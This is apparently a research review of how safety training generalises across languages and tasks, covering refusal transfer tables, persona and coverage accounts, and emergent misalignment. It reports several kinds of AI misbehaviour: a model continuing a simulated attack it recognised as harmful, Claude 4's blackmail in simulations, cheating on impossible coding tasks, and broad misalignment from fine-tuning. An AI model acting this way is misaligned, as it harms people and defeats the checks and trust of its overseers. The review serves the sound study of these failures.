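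They then trained a small classifier to read this layer and label requests harmful or benign, using the same three languages. Finally, they trained the whole model to respond to requests, with the classifier's score as an extra input. This stage used a version of KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, so ordinary KTO on the same data is the natural comparison. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers on the MultiJail benchmark. Thai, Swahili and Bengali were not in the training data.

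| Model and training | English | Korean | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, released | 13% | 37% | 17% | 39% | 46% |
| Llama, KTO | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Llama, LASA | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, released | 4% | 5% | 3% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen, KTO | 0% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| Qwen, LASA | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 13% |

Ordinary KTO transferred almost completely to Thai and substantially to Bengali, so refusal is less tied to its training languages than Yang and colleagues suggest. KTO didn't help Qwen in Swahili, but adding the classifier's score reduced harmful answers from 57% to 13% without any Swahili safety data. Qwen's activations must therefore already have contained information about harm that ordinary training didn't use. A second benchmark gave a similar result for Qwen in Swahili (73% with KTO and 25% with LASA), but LASA didn't help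 Llama in Bengali (15% with KTO and 17% with LASA).

It is less certain whether this information amounts to understanding. In the same Qwen model, Balani and Panda's classifier was much less reliable in Swahili when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones. LASA may therefore have taught Qwen to refuse anything in Swahili that sounds dangerous. The figures above count only harmful answers, so they would not show whether Qwen was also refusing harmless requests.

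Yang and colleagues also compared the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, in Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the results closely followed a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

safety accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × exam accuracy))

This is the most direct evidence that recognizing harm depends on general ability in a language. The curve fit closely (R² = 0.988), but it has three adjustable constants, and a close fit is easier to get when the models come from one family. Similar patterns appeared in Qwen3 and in other languages. Larger models are better at many things besides Swahili, so the curve can't show that comprehension alone caused the improvement. It also describes how well a classifier can read harm from the model, not how often the model refuses.

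### Necessary but not sufficient

On ordinary tasks, tuning a model in English tends to help most in the languages it represents most like English. English-only detoxification followed the same pattern in mGPT, though not in every model tested later. Poor comprehension therefore probably limits the transfer of safety much as it limits the transfer of other skills.

Comprehension appears to be necessary for selective refusal. If a model's activations barely distinguish a harmful request in Amharic from a harmless one with similar words, making the model more likely to refuse will make it refuse both. A model can still have a low rate of harmful answers without comprehension if it refuses everything or writes nonsense.

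The stronger claim, that comprehension is sufficient, is probably false. Qwen's results in Swahili are good evidence against it for blunt requests, since the same safety data had very different effects depending on whether training used what the model already represented. Language isn't the only obstacle, because Claude Mythos 5 continued its simulated attack in English even when it had information that usually led it to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

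Researchers do not yet know how much of the shortfall in low-resource languages comes from poor comprehension, because web share, exam scores and similarity to English only indirectly measure whether a model understood a particular request. In a better experiment, researchers would ask the model to explain each harmful request in its own words, have native speakers check the explanations, and compare refusal rates only on the requests the model understood. If the model then refused as often in Hausa as in English, poor comprehension would account for most of the difference.

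## Explanations that must fit both successes and failures

An explanation of what safety training changes has to fit both its successes and its failures. Training on English refusals eliminated most harmful answers in 11 other European languages, and rewards for good behavior in health conversations made a model less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks. But refusal training in 44 languages barely helped one model in Zulu. In a replay of its attack on a software project, Claude Mythos 5 could write that the attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

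| Account | What safety training changes | Where good behavior should spread |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Concepts, such as harm, that the model uses in many languages and tasks | Wherever an input activates the same concept strongly enough |
| Persona | Which character the model plays | Wherever the model plays that character, even on subjects missing from the data |
| Response style | Which of the styles learned in pretraining the model uses | Wherever a standard form of response, such as a refusal, is enough |
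| Coverage | Behavior in situations that resemble the training data | Less and less as situations differ from the data, until pretraining habits take over |

These accounts can all be partly true, and few experiments compare them directly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing results can't show which explanation of emergent misalignment is right, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training setups.

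### Concepts shared across languages and tasks

If a model uses one concept of harm for malware and hate speech, and for English and Polish, then training on some of these cases should also change its behavior in the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give the best evidence of such sharing between kinds of harm. They scored each of a model's parameters by

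importance = parameter × gradient of the loss on a harmful answer

A strongly negative score means that setting the parameter to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers left alone the parameters that mattered for harmless tasks. Of the rest, they set to zero those that mattered most for harmful answers, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even to jailbreaks. Zeroing parameters found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

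However, the altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. Here, the different harms share a mechanism for writing harmful answers, which is separate from the concept of harm. Removing these parameters also did not reduce emergent misalignment, which depended on another small set of parameters. So harmful answers and emergent misalignment probably don't come from a single concept of badness.

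Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that different datasets that cause emergent misalignment do not always produce the same misalignment direction in a model. In OLMo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

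### An example with a refusal threshold

A shared concept can explain failures as well as successes if it is weaker in some languages. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model refuses whenever its internal signal of harm exceeds a threshold. In English, a blunt request for a weapon produces a signal of 10, and a harmless request with alarming words produces 5. Both signals are 0.9 times as strong in language A and 0.4 times as strong in language B. Training on English refusals lowers the threshold from 12 to 6.

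| Invented example | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the harmful request | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Signal from the harmless request | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Harmful request before training (threshold 12) | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful request after training (threshold 6) | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless request after training | Answers | Answers | Answers |

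The same training succeeds in language A and fails in language B, although neither language was in the training data. Doubling the signal while leaving the threshold at 12 would have the same effect.

More English training could lower the threshold to 3. The model would then refuse the harmful request in language B, but it would also refuse the harmless one in English and in language A. A separate threshold of 3 for language B would avoid this. Aziz and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted their classifier with a few examples from each language.

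Real signals also vary from one request to the next. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every language, and each language has its own threshold halfway between the two kinds of request. The model would then choose wrongly on about 0.6% of requests in English but 16% in language B. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the signals from harmful and harmless requests overlap.

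The example fits much of the evidence on low-resource languages. It explains why adding the harm direction restores refusals in these languages but has to be done more strongly, and why Ivanova found that refusal directions transfer to varying degrees. It also explains why classifiers struggle to distinguish harmful requests in Amharic from harmless ones that look similar.

The threshold explanation doesn't account for drops in harmful answers that happen because the model doesn't understand the request. Nawal and colleagues tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify what a request was asking for. The models did so for 99.2% of requests in English, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request in those languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as they did for the same requests in English (71.0%, compared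 with 67.9%). When they didn't understand the request, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English.

The example also assumes that a strong enough signal always produces a refusal. After Aziz and colleagues' intervention, Qwen2.5 7B still failed to refuse some harmful requests in low-resource languages. In 67.8% of these failures, the classifier had labeled the request as harmful and the method had added the harm direction. The share was 50.3% in Llama and only 6.3% in Gemma.

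*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) points to a possible reason. In the multilingual model it studied, recognizing harm and writing a refusal were separate steps, and only the first was clearly about harm. The harm directions for English and Indic languages were closely aligned (0.90), but the internal change that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to them. Adding the harm direction in a middle layer made refusal look more likely in the layers just after it, but this effect disappeared before the output.

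Mythos 5 is the hardest case for the example to explain. One could add the pull of an unfinished task to the threshold. A pull of 5 would raise the threshold from 6 to 11, so the model would go ahead despite a signal of 10. But this addition could explain almost any failure unless researchers measured the pull separately. The example also doesn't explain why health conversations would reduce cheating on coding tasks, where the model had no harmful request to refuse.

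### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account that covers more than refusal. They propose that a model's behavior follows largely from the traits of one character, the Assistant, which later training selects and refines.

To predict what a training example will do, one asks what sort of character would respond that way. On a strict version of the account, which Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong, training works like updating on evidence:

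chance of a character after training ∝ chance before training × chance that this character would write the examples

In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began giving 38 as the number of US states. Someone who uses those names probably lived in the 19th century, so the model's other answers came to fit that period too.

The account is strongest when the same behavior has different effects in different contexts. Training on insecure code causes much less misalignment when the user asks for the code, presumably because a helpful person might also write it on request. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues used the same conversations about cheese to produce different values, depending on how earlier documents explained the assistant's preferences. Learning a concept of insecure code or of cheese would not explain these differences.

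Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Besides the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, they cite an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant. The same direction exists before any assistant training, when it represents helpful and professional people.

A single switch from a good character to a bad one is too simple an explanation, however. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior in 104 fine-tuned models. They compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions and found each pair's largest difference on any one behavior. The median of these differences was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Measurement noise accounted for about 0.07. Some of the differences may come from comparing fine-tuned versions of different original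 models. The persona account can allow for several bad characters, such as a malicious one and a careless one, but each added character makes the account harder to test.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told four models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

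The correlations behind that average differ widely between models. For evil prompts, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in OLMo 3.1. Fine-tuning OLMo 3.1 on insecure code gave almost the same correlation as the evil prompts did in that model. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that a model plays an evil character equally strongly in all situations, but a model could still play one more strongly in some situations than in others.

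*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain with the persona account. Models fine-tuned on the lowest-rated human answers to online chemistry questions became broadly misaligned, as expected, but so did models fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers, to a lesser degree. People who write highly rated chemistry answers are presumably trying to help, so damage to earlier safety training seems a more natural explanation.

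### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or it could learn to behave badly more broadly. In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that the broad solution is easier to reach because it is more efficient (a smaller change to the model fits the training data equally well) and more stable (small disturbances to the model worsen the fit less).

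Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. A run that found one would have fitted the training data at least as well as the others while staying better aligned elsewhere. On sets of 200 or more test questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was about 4 points out of 100. But none of the schedules rewarded the model for staying narrow, so this shows only that ordinary training is unlikely to find a narrow solution.

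Narrower solutions exist. Before fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of parameters linked to emergent misalignment. The models still learned the bad advice in the training data, but they showed much less misalignment on other subjects.

Models may tend to learn the broad solution partly because a narrow one needs an extra rule about when to behave badly. A dataset of only bad financial advice doesn't teach that rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that did teach one. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% of the recipes were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a question was about someone bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad behavior had still spread well beyond recipes, but only to prompts that suggested fish or the sea.

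The same reasoning suggests that good behavior learned from narrow safety training should generalize widely if nothing in the rest of the data teaches the model to limit it to certain contexts. The health-only run fits this, since the other 95% of its data may seldom have rewarded the opposite behavior. But if a model learns caution in chats and is rewarded for finishing agent tasks by any means, it could learn to be cautious only in chats. Zhang and colleagues suspect that narrow safety training could even make a model less safe elsewhere if it teaches refusals that are too specific to one subject, but they have not tested this.

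### A response style from pretraining

The superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to safety, implies that a model can already refuse and only needs a prompt to do so more often. Training should then take few examples, mainly affect how a response begins, and be easy to undo. It should help little where good behavior has no standard form, such as when an agent has to detect a problem halfway through a task.

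Refusal training fits these predictions well. A single refusal restored safe behavior in a damaged Llama 2 model, and starting responses with an apology eliminated most harmful answers in another model. Marks and colleagues add that, outside the chat format, trained assistants behave much like pretrained models. When they left out the usual formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a code file and completed the file.

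Researchers can also mistake style for better values. For example, realignment was less impressive once Rao and colleagues matched the length of the good and bad answers.

But safety training changes more than the opening of a response. Orgad and colleagues repeated their parameter test on checkpoints of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. After pretraining and fine-tuning, removing the parameters for harmful answers worked mostly by making the model refuse. From the preference-tuning (DPO) stage onward, removing them reduced harmful answers even when the researchers disabled refusal. Preference tuning apparently made the mechanism for harmful answers more separate from the rest of the model, although the extra training may also have contributed.

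The health-only result is also hard to explain by response style, because declining to cheat on a coding task has little in common with the style of a careful medical answer. Response style therefore plausibly explains why small refusal datasets work, but it does not explain well how the effects of rewarding good behavior spread.

### Coverage and pretraining habits

Anthropic attributed Claude 4's blackmail to a gap in safety training, which fits the coverage account. The company had also considered whether some of the training accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether training for other abilities had generalized badly. Anthropic (2026) described more such failures in newer models, after running simulations in summer 2026 with frontier models from six developers.

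The correlation between distance and misalignment is the most systematic support for the coverage account. Format matters as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, it caused 52.5% less misalignment on average, probably because the test questions looked more like requests for advice. Safety training in chats could weaken in agent tasks for the same reason. But these experiments used harmful training data, so measuring how the benefits of safety training decline with distance would be a more direct test.

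Resemblance is hard to define in this account. Health conversations don't look like coding tasks, and Basque doesn't look like any of the 44 languages that helped a model refuse requests in Basque. If resemblance means that the model represents two situations similarly, then coverage depends on shared concepts, and the two accounts make nearly the same predictions.

Distance from the training data also did not predict which small changes to a question would make a misaligned model's answers much more or less harmful. Adding a few random tokens could change their harmfulness by more than 50 points out of 100.

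The evidence that models fall back on pretraining habits in particular is only modest. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained versions they came from. Their harmlessness scores on 1,414 everyday questions had an average correlation of 0.30, so the pretrained models' scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. Tice and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because documents about good AI behavior that they added during pretraining still influenced their models after safety training.

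### What would count as an abstract value

An abstract value would have to guide a model's behavior whatever character the model is playing, even when acting on the value means giving something up. Four kinds of test could distinguish such a value from a harm detector or a persona.

| Test | Harm detector alone | Good persona | Abstract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful step comes up during a long task and nobody mentions it | The signal rises, but the model may continue | The model stops if it is still playing the character | The model stops |
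| The model writes text outside the assistant's role | The signal rises, with no set effect | Good behavior may fade | The model still avoids causing harm |
| The same action affects a simulation in one version and a real person in another | The signal may barely change | The response depends on the character | The model treats the two cases differently |
| Avoiding serious harm means failing the task | The signal doesn't settle the conflict | The response depends on the character | The model accepts failure |

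Passing all four tests would still not be enough, because separate habits could produce the same results. Researchers would also need to show that blocking a single internal representation makes the model behave worse in all four. The model should still be able to recognize harm afterward, as Orgad and colleagues' models could. Otherwise, the researchers might only have damaged its ability to recognize harm.

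Researchers would also need to work out which value they had found. The cheese conversations were compatible with two values. Similarly, a model that refuses to help with a crime might care about the victim, the law or its developer's approval. Tests would have to include cases where these motives would lead to different actions.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close to showing that safety training affects what a model writes outside the assistant's role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask for help with a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. It also tended to favor heads across 50 versions of the message, while the pretrained model typically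 gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text the model was writing for somebody else. Marks and colleagues note that this could be a real preference of the underlying model, or just the assistant's traits carrying over into other text. The model also gave up nothing by choosing heads, whereas Mythos 5 would have had to leave its exercise unfinished.
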